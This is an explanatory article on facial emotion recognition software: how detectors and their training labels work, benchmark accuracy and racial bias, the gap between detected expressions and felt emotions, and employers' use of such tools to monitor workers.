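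The detector then turns the cropped picture into numbers. Some detectors estimate the strength of individual action units, so a scowl gets a high value for lowered brows and a low one for raised lip corners. Many recent detectors instead use a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal settings during training, to find whatever patterns in the picture help separate emotion labels. These learned features need not correspond to muscles. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat, 2026) notes that networks can pick up features that interfere with correct predictions. For example, if most of the brightly lit faces in the training pictures were smiling, a network might treat bright light as a sign of happiness.

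In the last step, a classifier scores each emotion on a fixed list. The detector outputs the emotion with the highest score, often with a percentage that developers call its confidence. General-purpose AI models that accept images, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, can do this without a separate classifier. The user supplies a picture of a face and asks which emotion on the list it expresses.

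Computer scientists usually call this task facial expression recognition. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) defines it as recognising what a face displays, and uses a separate term, facial affect recognition, for inferring a state that nobody else can observe directly, such as felt emotion, pain or depression. Companies have not always distinguished the two. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, Microsoft was offering a service advertised as able to detect what a person in a video was feeling.

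### Where the labels come from

Developers train a detector on thousands of labeled pictures, adjusting the network until its output matches the labels. What the detector learns therefore depends on who chose the labels and how.

Early datasets often labelled each face with the expression the person had been asked to make. The makers of JAFFE, a 1998 dataset, asked ten Japanese women to perform six facial expressions, according to *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025). *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti, 2026) notes that this method spares researchers the work of labelling, since they already know which expression they asked for. A woman posing an angry face is therefore labelled angry even if she felt bored.

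Some detectors still learn from posed pictures. *OpenAHBU* (2026) describes an open-source face-analysis toolkit that learned to recognise expressions from nine datasets, three of them made under controlled conditions. In one of the three, CK+, 123 people performed set facial movements on request.

Most newer datasets use images from the internet. According to *Faces or Models?* (2026), AffectNet contains more than a million images, and people labelled about 450,000 of them by hand. RAF-DB has only about 30,000 images, but around 40 people labelled each one. The annotators saw a face and chose a word for it, so the label records their impression. They often disagree, and Cardia Neto and colleagues cite agreement of about 60 per cent between annotators on AffectNet.

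Other datasets use film clips. DFEW contains 16,372, and ten annotators labelled each one as happy, sad, neutral, angry, surprise, disgust or fear. The actors' own feelings are unknown. Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026) report in *When Models Disagree with the Majority* that at least six annotators agreed on 12,059 clips. The standard test uses only clips with this level of agreement, so the quarter that annotators disagreed on most does not affect a detector's score.

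Developers describe datasets from the internet and films as "in the wild", to distinguish them from laboratory recordings. Khan and Stinson examined 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, and judged 46.5 per cent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 per cent of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. They classed a smile as posed if the cheeks did not rise with the lip corners. For other faces, they looked for recognisable actors, plain studio backgrounds, or someone looking straight into the camera under strong artificial light.

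The rule for smiles is doubtful because raised cheeks are a poor test of sincerity. Khan and Stinson also sampled each emotion equally, but both datasets contain far more happy faces than any other kind, so their percentages do not describe the datasets as a whole. Still, the actors and studio backgrounds are good evidence that many "wild" faces were performances for a camera.

### What the confidence score means

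A confidence score of 67 per cent for "angry" looks like a 67 per cent chance that the person is angry. Suppose a network gives a frowning face raw scores of 2 for angry, 1 for neutral and 0 for sad. The usual formula, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

confidence in "angry" = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 67 per cent

The formula makes the percentages add up to 100, so they depend on which words are on the list. If the list also included "concentrating" and the network gave it a score of 3, the confidence in "angry" would fall to 24 per cent, although the face had not changed. Russell's objection to giving human observers a short list of answers applies to software too.

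Training pushes a detector's confidence scores towards the frequency of the labels in its training data. If annotators labelled 80 out of 100 similar frowning faces "angry", a well-trained network will label the next such face "angry" with about 80 per cent confidence. This score is a good forecast of what annotators would call the face, but it would be the same if all 100 people had been concentrating, because the training data doesn't include what they felt.

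Even as a prediction of how people would label a clip, a detector's score loses information when developers train only on the majority vote. A clip that six raters labeled neutral and four labeled sad then counts as neutral, the same as a clip that all ten labeled neutral.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that some disagreement about a face would remain however many annotators looked at it, and that a handful of annotators cannot show how much. A confident label therefore does not prove that the face had one clear meaning. Inoshita concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say about it, which also requires the explicit moral premise that a system should not have authority over something it cannot recover. The statistical argument concerns annotators' judgments, so it would not rule out a detector that learned from people's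 own reports.

### From video to movement, from movement to label, from label to feeling

A detector correctly infers a feeling from a video only if it registers how the face moved, it matches the label that observers would give that movement, and that label reflects what the person felt. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare programs, cover the first two conditions together but not the third. They compare the detector's output with observers' labels, without using the person's own account of the feeling.

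Good accuracy on a benchmark can therefore go with poor accuracy about feelings. Suppose a detector's anger score has a correlation of .8 with observers' ratings of anger, and those ratings have a correlation of .3 with people's own reports. The .3 is an illustration, but Durán and Fernández-Dols found the same average correlation between the strength of a feeling and the strength of its predicted expression. If the detector has no information about the feeling beyond what the observers' ratings contain, the two correlations multiply:

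.8 × .3 = .24

The multiplication works because a correlation is the expected change in one measure when the other rises by one unit, with both measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A detector score one unit above average goes with an observer rating .8 units above average, and each unit of the rating goes with .3 units of reported anger.

Without the assumption about other information, correlations of .8 and .3 are mathematically compatible with any correlation from −.33 to .81 between the detector's score and the feeling. A detector could do better than .24 if it used a sign of anger that observers miss, but training it only on observer labels rewards only what helps to predict those labels. The detector would also copy observers' mistakes, including giving too much weight to raised cheeks when judging happiness.

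A correlation of .24 between the detector's scores and people's anger means that the higher scorer of two people is the angrier one about 58 per cent of the time, assuming that scores and feelings follow a bell curve. A detector that matched the observers' ratings perfectly would raise this only to 60 per cent. If those ratings had a correlation of .6 with feelings instead of .3, the original detector would pick the angrier person about 66 per cent of the time. A better source of labels would therefore improve accuracy much more than software that matches the existing labels more closely.

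Georgiou and colleagues list several conditions that can prevent a detector from identifying facial movements correctly in video: extreme head angles, glasses, masks, hands in front of the face, uneven light, motion blur and low resolution. A detector that uses learned features doesn't output facial movements, so its user can't tell whether a wrong label came from a badly lit face or from a bad interpretation of a clearly visible one.

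### Benchmark scores

The table shows accuracy on three widely used datasets. The third column is for programs trained on other images from the same dataset, and the fourth is for the best general-purpose model in a recent test, with no extra training. The tests differ in detail, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Random guessing among seven labels would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

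| Dataset | Faces | Trained on the dataset | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | Internet photographs | 91–95% | 79% |
| AffectNet | Internet photographs | 67% | 51% |
| DFEW | Film clips | 75% | 58% |

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Emotion Recognition through Dirichlet Parameterization* (2026) lists two programs from 2024 that scored 93.54 and 94.76 per cent on RAF-DB. The program in *Sparse Attention to Emotion* (2026) scored 91.13 per cent with less computation. AffectNet is harder, partly because its annotators agreed with one another less.

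Overall accuracy overstates how well a detector recognises emotions when most of the faces are happy or neutral. With one of its settings, the program in *Sparse Attention to Emotion* correctly classified 90.51 per cent of all RAF-DB images, but its average accuracy with each emotion counted equally was 84.96 per cent. The difference was larger on DFEW for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with downloadable weights. After Pandey and colleagues gave it extra training on that dataset, it scored 75.40 per cent overall but 65.68 per cent with each label counted equally.

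Some of the remaining errors are debatable, because some annotators gave the same answer. Pandey and colleagues found that the trained version of Qwen3-VL gave the majority's label for 75 per cent of clips and a label chosen by a minority of the ten annotators for another 16 per cent. To test whether the minority matches were luck, they shuffled the model's wrong answers among similar clips. On clips that had divided the annotators, 69 per cent of the real errors matched at least one annotator's label, compared with 41 per cent of the shuffled ones. The model was evidently responding to ambiguities that people had also noticed in those particular faces.

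*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 general-purpose models on 11,072 images from four datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 61.55 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy was only 23.23 per cent, mostly because it answered "neutral" when a picture was blurry. Most of the models recognised more than 80 per cent of happy faces but almost no contemptuous ones.

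Zhang and colleagues then built a specialised model, UniFER-7B, which scored 68.84 per cent and explains its answers. To teach it to explain, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly 360,000 pictures with the correct labels and had it write reasoning that led to each label. They also supplied rules, such as that anger typically involves frowning, wide-open eyes and downturned mouth corners. After discarding poor examples, they trained UniFER-7B on about 229,000 of these explanations. When such a model justifies the label "angry" by pointing to a frown and wide eyes, it is largely repeating the rule, so its explanation may describe the face correctly but adds no evidence that the person was angry.

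The choice of prompt can also change how accurate a model appears. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which four psychology experts had rated portraits on 40 emotions. One of the benchmark's prompts required a model to name exactly 25 emotions for every face. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance. With a different prompt, it agreed with them almost as much as two experts agreed with each other.

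Hallmen and colleagues asked eleven models a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion and recorded the probability each model gave "yes". With this method, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did on the five emotions the experts agreed about most. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged .553 and pairs of experts .468. Hume Face, a commercial detector, scored .463, about the same as the experts. On photographs of real people posing expressions, the new method brought only small and inconsistent gains.

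This is strong evidence that software can match observers' impressions at least as well as another trained observer can. It doesn't show that software can detect feelings, because the 2,500 portraits came from image generators and there were no feelings to detect. The experts also agreed poorly with one another on most of the 40 emotions. One rated a face 7 out of 7 for relief, while two others saw no relief in it.

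Newer general-purpose models do not necessarily recognize emotion accurately. *Chehre* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra and several older models on 2,111 videos of facial expressions in the summer of 2026. Accuracy was low overall, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the older models, did best, although the test switched off GPT-5.6-Terra's step-by-step reasoning. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, found that video models trained for the task did much better on DFEW than untuned general-purpose ones, especially on disgust, fear and surprise. Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the general-purpose figures probably understate how well current software can label emotions.

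### When the pictures change

A detector is usually less accurate on datasets it wasn't trained on. Jamróz and colleagues trained three leading programs separately on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW (about 92,000 labelled internet images), then tested every version on all three datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the best program, POSTER++.

| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
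|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

The accuracy of the POSTER++ version trained on RAF-DB fell from 92 per cent on that dataset to about half on the other two. DAN's accuracy fell from 76 per cent on RAF-DB to 37 per cent on ExpW. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) lists similar results for nine methods trained on RAF-DB, which scored between 43 and 52 per cent on AffectNet. RAF-DB is also an easier test, since the version of POSTER++ trained on AffectNet did better on RAF-DB than on AffectNet.

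Image quality probably explains part of the drop, since some faces in ExpW are only 23 pixels across. But Jamróz and colleagues attribute much of it to the labels. Different people labelled each dataset, following different conventions, so the typical "sad" face differs between datasets. POSTER++ trained on RAF-DB often confused surprise with fear on AffectNet, and sadness with neutral or disgust. When trained on ExpW, which has many neutral faces, it classified too many faces as neutral.

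Datasets differ in their labelling as well as their pictures. If only the pictures differed, a detector that performed well on several datasets might be safe to use on a new one. Differences in labelling are harder to deal with because there is no agreed answer for the detector to learn. A company's webcam footage is in effect another new dataset, usually without labels, so a buyer cannot tell from a score of 92 per cent on RAF-DB how well the detector will perform on it.

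### Errors that differ by race

Khan and Stinson also tested whether detectors treat people of different races alike. They ran two programs, one trained on RAF-DB and one on AffectNet, on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs labelled with the race that observers perceived. They then took samples of the faces that the programs had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, and counted how many were smiling or neutral.

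| Race that observers perceived | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

Among faces with negative labels, white faces were less likely to be smiling or neutral than faces in any other group in the table. Chance could explain the difference in smiles between Latino and white faces, but not the other differences. The result for neutral faces is particularly worrying for any use in which people spend hours looking at a screen.

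A third of the Black faces with negative labels were smiling, but that does not mean a third of smiling Black people received a negative label. The comparison with white faces also assumes that the photographs of each group contain a similar mix of expressions. If FairFace included fewer scowling Black people than scowling white people, smiling faces would make up a larger share of the negative labels for Black people even with an unbiased program. A better test would compare the labels given to photographs of people from each group making the same facial movements.

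The bias could come from the pictures or from the people who labelled them. Khan and Stinson sampled images from AffectNet and RAF-DB, but only 4 per cent showed people with the darkest skin, too few to check whether the annotators had been biased. They cite evidence that people tend to judge expressions more negatively on faces of another race. If the annotators did so here, adding more photographs of dark-skinned people labelled by the same annotators would strengthen a detector's bias.

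### Tests against what people say they feel

In 2020, researchers compared eight commercial classifiers with human observers on posed and spontaneous expressions. The observers did better overall, and the classifiers did worse on the spontaneous expressions than on the posed ones. Few tests compare a detector with people's own reports of what they felt, but a 2021 study did. Researchers filmed people doing tasks meant to evoke emotions and asked them what they had felt. When 1,383 observers and Affdex, a commercial classifier, judged 232 of the videos, both were poor at inferring the reported feelings. Because the observers did badly too, software that imitated them better would not have solved the problem. Both studies are old by the standards of computer vision.

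In a more recent test, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each hold two conversations with a talking robot and afterwards say what they had felt. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* reports that the facial detector matched their answers 23.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 16.7 per cent. These figures exclude conversations after which people reported calmness, attention or another state the detector had no label for. By the paper's counts, about 21 conversations remained and the detector got five right, which is too small a sample to distinguish the result from guessing.

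The detector labelled people disgusted or angry in 25 of the 40 conversations, although most reported feeling happy, calm or attentive. People said they had felt attentive in eight of the conversations, and the detector labelled them disgusted in five of those. Dragut and colleagues attribute these errors to a "poker face" effect, in which people look stern while concentrating on the unfamiliar task of talking to a machine, even if they are enjoying it.

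A detector can classify a person's expression correctly and still fail to detect the emotion. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports that a detector classed 15 of 24 participants as neutral throughout the most uncomfortable ride, which combined a brisk driving style with a pedestrian crossing the road. The researchers checked the videos and found that the detector had classified the visible expressions accurately, but the participants' discomfort had produced no expression it could detect.

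Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*. In their study, 40 people talked about recipes with a robot that sometimes deliberately interrupted, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant remarks. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The researchers trained software to spot mistakes from the videos, using these answers instead of observers' judgements, but it still did barely better than chance.

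When Janssens and colleagues trained the software on a separate set of 139 short clips, in which people looked either obviously confused or neutral, it could recognise the confusion. Human raters who watched the robot conversations caught only about half of the mistakes. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often noticed a mistake but gave the robot no sign of it. In some cases they may have had no feeling to show, since a person can decide that a remark is irrelevant without feeling any emotion.

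Researchers have found a similar gap in speech and text. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested models trained on observers' ratings of speech against speakers' own reports of how they felt, and performance fell on every dataset. The models largely failed to predict how calm or excited speakers said they felt. They could predict how pleasant the feeling was, provided they took into account how much the subject mattered to the speaker.

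### What developers can repair

Most of the remedies that developers have proposed for these problems improve the match between facial movements and observer labels. The simplest is to ask more people to label each face. In the data that Hallmen and colleagues analysed, the average of three experts' ratings agreed better with a fourth expert's ratings (.563) than one expert's ratings agreed with another's (.468). Averaging more ratings gives a more stable record of how a face looks to people, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

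Another remedy is to keep the disagreement. Cardia Neto and colleagues compare forcing one label on a mixed expression to deciding whether a cyan object is green or blue. They developed a method that automatically relabels AffectNet, giving each face percentages across many emotions, and trained a program to predict them. Pandey and colleagues want benchmarks to retain every annotator's vote and to report how often a detector's errors match an annotator's vote. A detector that outputs "60 per cent neutral, 40 per cent sad" is more informative than one that outputs "neutral", but the percentages still describe how observers see the face.

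Domain adaptation methods try to reduce the loss of accuracy when a detector is applied to a new dataset. Georgiou and colleagues describe programs that align the features of the old images with those of the new ones, or that adjust a detector while it is in use. These methods can restore a detector's ability to recognize movements in video when the problem is a different camera or poor light, but they can't determine which annotators were right when two datasets label similar faces differently.

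Developers add context or speech to make a detector's labels better match what people feel. In the experiment by Dragut and colleagues, a language model that analysed what people said matched the emotions they reported in 45 per cent of the conversations, far more often than the facial detector, although it had many more emotions to choose from. It correctly identified 12 of the 14 cases of happiness but only one of the eight cases of attention. It also confused the topic with the mood, so it could label someone who cheerfully described a frightening experience as afraid. Context also changes how likely each emotion is before the software analyses a face, so its benefits depend on base rates.

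Developers can also calibrate a detector to one person by recording her usual face and measuring changes from it. This should stop the detector from labelling someone with naturally low brows as permanently angry. Links between face and feeling are also generally closer in comparisons within one person than in comparisons between people. But the baseline shows only that her face has changed. To learn what the change means, the developer would need many recordings paired with her own reports of what she felt, and even in laboratories the links within one person were weak for several emotions.

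Training on self-reports goes further by removing observers altogether. Self-reports are scarce, and the robot experiment shows that they aren't enough when the face reveals little. Still, only this kind of data could teach a detector to use signs of emotion that observers miss.

The most cautious proposal is to describe movements without inferring emotions. A program could record that a person's brows were lowered for four seconds and leave out the word "angry". It would no longer have to infer an emotion label from a movement or a feeling from a label, so it would need testing only against expert coders. Khan and Stinson suggest something similar. They want developers to adopt Fridlund's view of facial expressions and build tools that read what people deliberately show one another. They think such tools suit communication far better than security. A record of lowered brows can still mislead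 if a manager reads it and concludes that the person was angry.

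## Why reading emotion is harder at work

Developers mostly test emotion detectors on internet photographs, film clips and volunteers in laboratories. Employees are in a different position because their job may require them to show some feelings and hide others, and because the software's results may go to the person who decides whether they keep that job.

### Where employers use emotion detectors

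Employers seldom publish how their software analyses workers' faces, so some of the most detailed accounts come from the workers. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 people in the United States, six of whom knew their employer used software to infer their feelings. One worked in a call centre that analysed webcam recordings of its staff. The company asked for his consent, but he felt obliged to give it and said that a colleague who didn't sign had to leave. A schoolteacher described software that analysed her face and voice during remote lessons and counted the results towards her performance.

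Some employers use webcam software to track eye movements, shifts of the body and facial expressions to judge whether staff are attentive enough, according to *AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a workplace surveillance bill. Other programs are for meetings, such as MorphCast, which Ellen Cushing tried on herself.

HireVue, which sells software for recorded job interviews, used to score applicants partly on their facial movements but later stopped. Cameras pointed at drivers are mostly used to detect drowsiness and distraction, not emotion. Amazon, for example, has installed cameras in delivery vans to warn drivers who seem distracted.

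*Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) examined 86 patent applications. Many claimed to reveal workers' true internal states, including ones they meant to conceal, and some proposed using the results to hire, fire or call the police. In one, an employer could consult records of tiredness, stress and anger when deciding whom to lay off. Patent applications describe what inventors hope to sell, so employers may not be using these systems.

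Marketing is also weak evidence of use. Roemmich and colleagues cite an industry forecast that half of American employers would use emotion AI to monitor their employees' mental wellbeing by 2024, but emotion AI includes software that analyses text, voices and heart rates as well as faces. The researchers add that vendors' claims to improve an organisation's results lack good scientific support.

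### Displays that belong to the job

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied airline staff and in 1983 named part of their work emotional labour. She defined it as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", which the worker sells for a wage (CEMID Project, *Emotional labor/Emotional work*). She estimated that close to a third of American jobs involved some of it, and that it fell disproportionately on women in service jobs (City St George's, *What is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong*, 2022).

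Workers can show the emotion their job calls for in two ways. In surface acting, they change only their expression, as when a tired waiter smiles. In deep acting, they try to change the feeling itself, as when a flight attendant talks herself into being calm before she reassures a passenger. A detector might well be right to label the flight attendant calm, but it would be wrong to label the waiter happy.

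A smile that a job requires is weak evidence of how someone feels. Suppose, for illustration, that a hotel receptionist is in a good mood half the time, and that she smiles at 95 per cent of guests when she is and 85 per cent when she isn't. When she smiles, the probability that she is in a good mood rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. The absence of a smile is more informative, since it means a 75 per cent chance that she isn't in a good mood, but it happens with only one guest in ten.

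Software could still check very accurately whether the receptionist had smiled. An employer can therefore use a detector to enforce smiling even if its output is almost useless as evidence of what workers feel. A representative told Roemmich and colleagues that at a call centre with monitored calls, staff heard an automated whisper telling them to smile more if the software rated them as not perky enough.

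Enforcement of this kind probably encourages surface acting, because a worker can put on a smile much faster than she can change her mood. *Persona-mediated dissociation* cites a recent meta-analysis that linked surface acting to depression, anxiety and insomnia but found no consistent link between deep acting and poor mental health. These are associations, so unhappy workers may do more surface acting because they have more to hide.

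Emotion is also hard to read in jobs that don't require smiling at customers. Office workers lower their brows to concentrate, and people who lift boxes or clean floors hold whatever posture the task requires. Rage and terror, which might show more clearly, are uncommon in most jobs, so most alarms will be false. People also behave differently when they know that software is analysing them. One schoolteacher learned to control her face and lower her voice so that the software would not detect stress or her disagreement with an automated lesson plan.

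### Do hidden feelings leak out?

Ekman popularised the idea that feelings people hide still show in micro-expressions lasting between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, which would make managed faces easier to read. The proposed mechanism is that separate brain systems for voluntary and involuntary facial movements compete, and the suppressed expression briefly appears before the person regains control. An ordinary webcam records about 30 frames a second, so the shortest micro-expressions would occupy one or two frames and the longest about six.

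The idea came from two researchers who replayed films of psychotherapy sessions at different speeds and noticed that a patient's face could change from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames. Ekman and Friesen later asked nursing students to describe a pleasant film honestly, and to hide their distress while watching a film of amputations and burns. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* reports that untrained observers could not tell from the students' faces when they were being honest. Ekman and Friesen then reported that four experienced analysts usually could, but did not describe the analysts' procedure or give detailed results.

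Other researchers who counted micro-expressions found few. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes a study by Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke in which only 2 per cent of 700 genuine and falsified expressions were brief enough to be micro-expressions. They also studied people who had appealed on television for the return of a missing relative, some of whom had killed the relative. They counted six micro-expressions among the liars and eight among the truth-tellers.

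The best evidence in favour comes from Matsumoto and Hwang's *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (2018). They randomly assigned 77 people to steal a $100 cheque or just look at it. Before reaching the cheque, everyone had to convince a uniformed interviewer of their innocence, with money at stake. Two coders who did not know who was lying then timed the emotional expressions on each face. The table shows how many of the 76 people analysed made at least one negative expression within each time limit.

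| Expressions counted | Liars (40) | Truth-tellers (36) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| Up to 0.3 seconds | 4 | 0 |
| Up to 0.4 seconds | 12 | 0 |
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 19 | 3 |
| Under 1 second | 33 | 10 |

Only one liar made a negative expression within Ekman's limit of a fifth of a second, so the result does not support micro-expressions as he defined them. Slightly longer expressions did separate the liars from the truth-tellers. Matsumoto and Hwang argue that the traditional limit was arbitrary, because nobody had measured how long concealed expressions last. But they decline to say whether the brief expressions were involuntary. The liars may simply have felt worse, since they reported more guilt and fear as the experiment went on. Matsumoto and Hwang call the study exploratory and want others to repeat it with more people. Matsumoto also has a commercial interest in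 face reading through the company Humintell.

An employer who adopted the half-second limit would be looking for any negative expression. If one employee in 20 had something to hide, and the rates in the table held at work, fewer than one in four flagged employees would be hiding anything.

*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* cites a controlled test in which people who had used a micro-expression training tool detected lies slightly less often than chance. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of research have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying. Some researchers still treat micro-expressions as a way to see the real emotions people try to hide, as in *The establishment of dynamic microexpression training tool* (2026).

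Fridlund attributes such traces to a conflict between intentions. His explanation could also fit the nursing students, who wanted to look both sympathetic and unshaken, as nurses must. An irritable employee who smiles at a client may also want to be polite, and a detector that revealed his irritation would not have caught him lying.

### Fifteen office workers and their diaries

Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, tested an emotion detector on people doing their own jobs. They recruited nine women and six men at a large technology company, mostly in research roles, and put a webcam on top of each person's monitor for a day with no more than two meetings. The software scored seven emotions and "neutral", and logged typing, mouse use and distance from the screen. Its emotion labels were about 87 per cent accurate, but its training labels came from online raters.

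The participants wrote down how they felt every half hour or whenever they started a new task. They produced 104 hours of software data and 331 diary entries, and software data was available for 215 of the entries. The researchers sorted both the feelings in the diaries and the software's labels into positive, neutral and negative, counting the labels for happiness and surprise as positive. They then compared each entry with the software's output for the five minutes before it.

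"Neutral" almost always had the highest score, and for 11 of the 15 people it did so in every interval of the day. Kaur and colleagues therefore also looked at the lower scores for other emotions, which they call subtle micro-expressions. Scores averaged over five minutes are not micro-expressions in Ekman's sense, and some may have been noise. In a second measure, they used only "spikes", when an emotion rose above the person's average, and ignored any emotion that the software detected for at least 90 per cent of the day.

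| Software measure | Agreement with the diary |
|---|---|
| Strongest emotion | 35.4% |
| Strongest emotion, adjusted for computer activity | 30.2% |
| Spikes | 36.3% |
| Spikes, adjusted for computer activity | 58.6% |

The diaries contained a fairly even mix of positive, neutral and negative feelings, so random guesses would have matched them about a third of the time. Software using the face alone did barely better, even though it only had to tell these three kinds of feeling apart.

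To adjust for activity, the researchers changed a negative or neutral label to positive when someone was typing or clicking more than usual and leaning towards the screen. They had learned from the interviews that the software labelled people negative when they were absorbed in a task, even though they felt good. The adjustment improved agreement by 22 percentage points and left only 15 of the 215 entries with a label opposite to the diary's.

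However, the rule came from the same 15 people the researchers tested it on, so it would probably do worse on others. It also assumes that busy people are happy, which may be true of researchers on a quiet day but could be wrong for a clerk rushing to clear a backlog. Most of the improvement came from the keyboard and mouse, so the result is weak evidence that the camera is useful.

When the participants saw charts of their own data the next day, they judged 85 per cent of the 215 points accurate. This figure is much higher than the agreement with their diaries, but their judgments covered the activity data as well as the emotion labels, and most had expected the software to do badly. Seeing a plausible chart may also have influenced what they remembered.

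The participants' explanations of the errors are more useful than the percentage. One participant noticed that the software consistently classified yawns as surprise, presumably because both involve a wide-open mouth and raised brows. Another was often labeled contemptuous and thought this came from glancing sideways whenever someone walked past the office. A third, who was short and sat far from the screen, looked up at it all day and was labeled angry. Friends had also told this person that they looked angry, so a detector that matched human observers perfectly would have made the same mistake.

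The study was small and covered one day at one company, and face-reading software has improved since. A better study would follow many employees in different jobs for weeks and test any adjustments on new people. *Smile, You're on Heavy-Handed Camera* describes a step in that direction. Researchers at Cambridge recorded 12 people in a simulated office, on a simulated production line and in a teleconference, because existing datasets did not adequately represent how people express emotion at work. But simulated work leaves out the pressure of a real boss, which is one of the main reasons people control their expressions.

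### What monitored workers report

The interviews by Roemmich and colleagues show what can happen once employers act on the output. The call-centre worker described constant worry, and said monitoring took energy that people could have put into their work. The teacher's employer coached staff who were not expressing themselves "the right way", and warned that it might not rehire them. A healthcare aide described a colleague whose employer questioned her about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients. The colleague felt forced to reveal that she was pregnant, and eventually left.

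The software may have been right that the pregnant woman felt bad. A correct inference can still harm someone, because it can reveal what she had chosen to keep private and because an employer can easily mistake the cause of the feeling. The interviewees pointed out that people at work also react to bad news about their families or even a cancelled television programme.

Several workers used emotional labour to protect their privacy, keeping a pleasant face so that the software, and therefore their employer, would have nothing else to record. This adds to the work of anyone whose job already requires a pleasant face, and further weakens the link between face and feeling that the software depends on.

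With only 15 interviewees, the study can show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are. Nine of them knew of no such software at their workplace and were imagining how they would react. Corvite and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers from a larger group of 395 American adults. They first asked participants to imagine an employer inferring their emotions for purposes such as the early diagnosis of mental illness. Even after reading about these supposed advantages, 32 per cent expected no benefit to themselves. Others saw possible benefits, such as more support with their health, but also worried about wrong inferences and loss of privacy. The sample over-represented people of colour, people of minority genders and people with experience of mental illness, so the 32 per cent is not an estimate for the whole country.

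### Tiredness and attention

Drowsiness monitoring has a better scientific basis than emotion monitoring because researchers can test it against drivers' mistakes, and they have no equivalent test for anger or contentment. A tired driver's eyelids close slowly and stay closed for longer, and a camera can measure the share of time they cover most of the pupil. Researchers can keep volunteers awake overnight, record their eyelids, and count how often they miss a signal or drift out of their lane in a simulator. These mistakes don't depend on anyone's opinion, including the volunteers' own sense of how tired they are, so if long eye closures predict them, the measure works for its purpose.

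Trust for London's *Data on our minds* also distinguishes measuring fatigue from measuring emotion. It notes that measuring fatigue can help reduce accidents, while emotions are hard to measure because people's physical responses differ and often don't show. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a supervisor in a plant with dangerous machinery who also saw value in detecting fatigue but feared how the software would interpret her face.

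The software could only name emotions, and it labeled the office worker's yawns "surprise." It had detected a real movement, but the worker said the high surprise scores came from being tired. If the developers had checked whether the yawns predicted mistakes, they might have had a useful fatigue monitor.

Fatigue monitors make errors too. A driver who glances down at the dashboard may seem to have closed her eyes, and people with naturally narrow eyes need a different threshold. But an employer can find these errors by comparing the alarms with how people actually drove.

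Attention is harder to measure than fatigue but easier than emotion. A camera can tell fairly well whether a driver is looking at the road, and a driver who isn't will miss hazards. Gaze is a less reliable sign of attention at a desk, because an analyst may look away from the screen while solving a problem, or look at it while thinking about something else. The employer would do better to check the analysis than to track the analyst's gaze.

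The California bill makes a similar distinction. According to the committee's analysis, it would let employers use surveillance tools for safety unless the tools use AI to infer certain things about workers, including their emotional state. A fatigue alarm would be allowed only if nobody used its readings to judge workers' moods.

### Who bears the errors

Detectors make more mistakes about people whose faces differ from those in the training data. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to raise the corners of the mouth, and a stroke can leave one side of the mouth permanently lowered. Even software calibrated to the person's usual face couldn't detect a smile that their muscles can't form. A friendliness score for a receptionist with such a condition would largely measure the disability.

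Non-autistic observers often misread autistic people's facial expressions, and a detector trained on those observers' labels will tend to make the same mistakes. Many autistic people already mask, or hide their natural behaviour, at work, and a camera that scores their expressions gives them another reason to.

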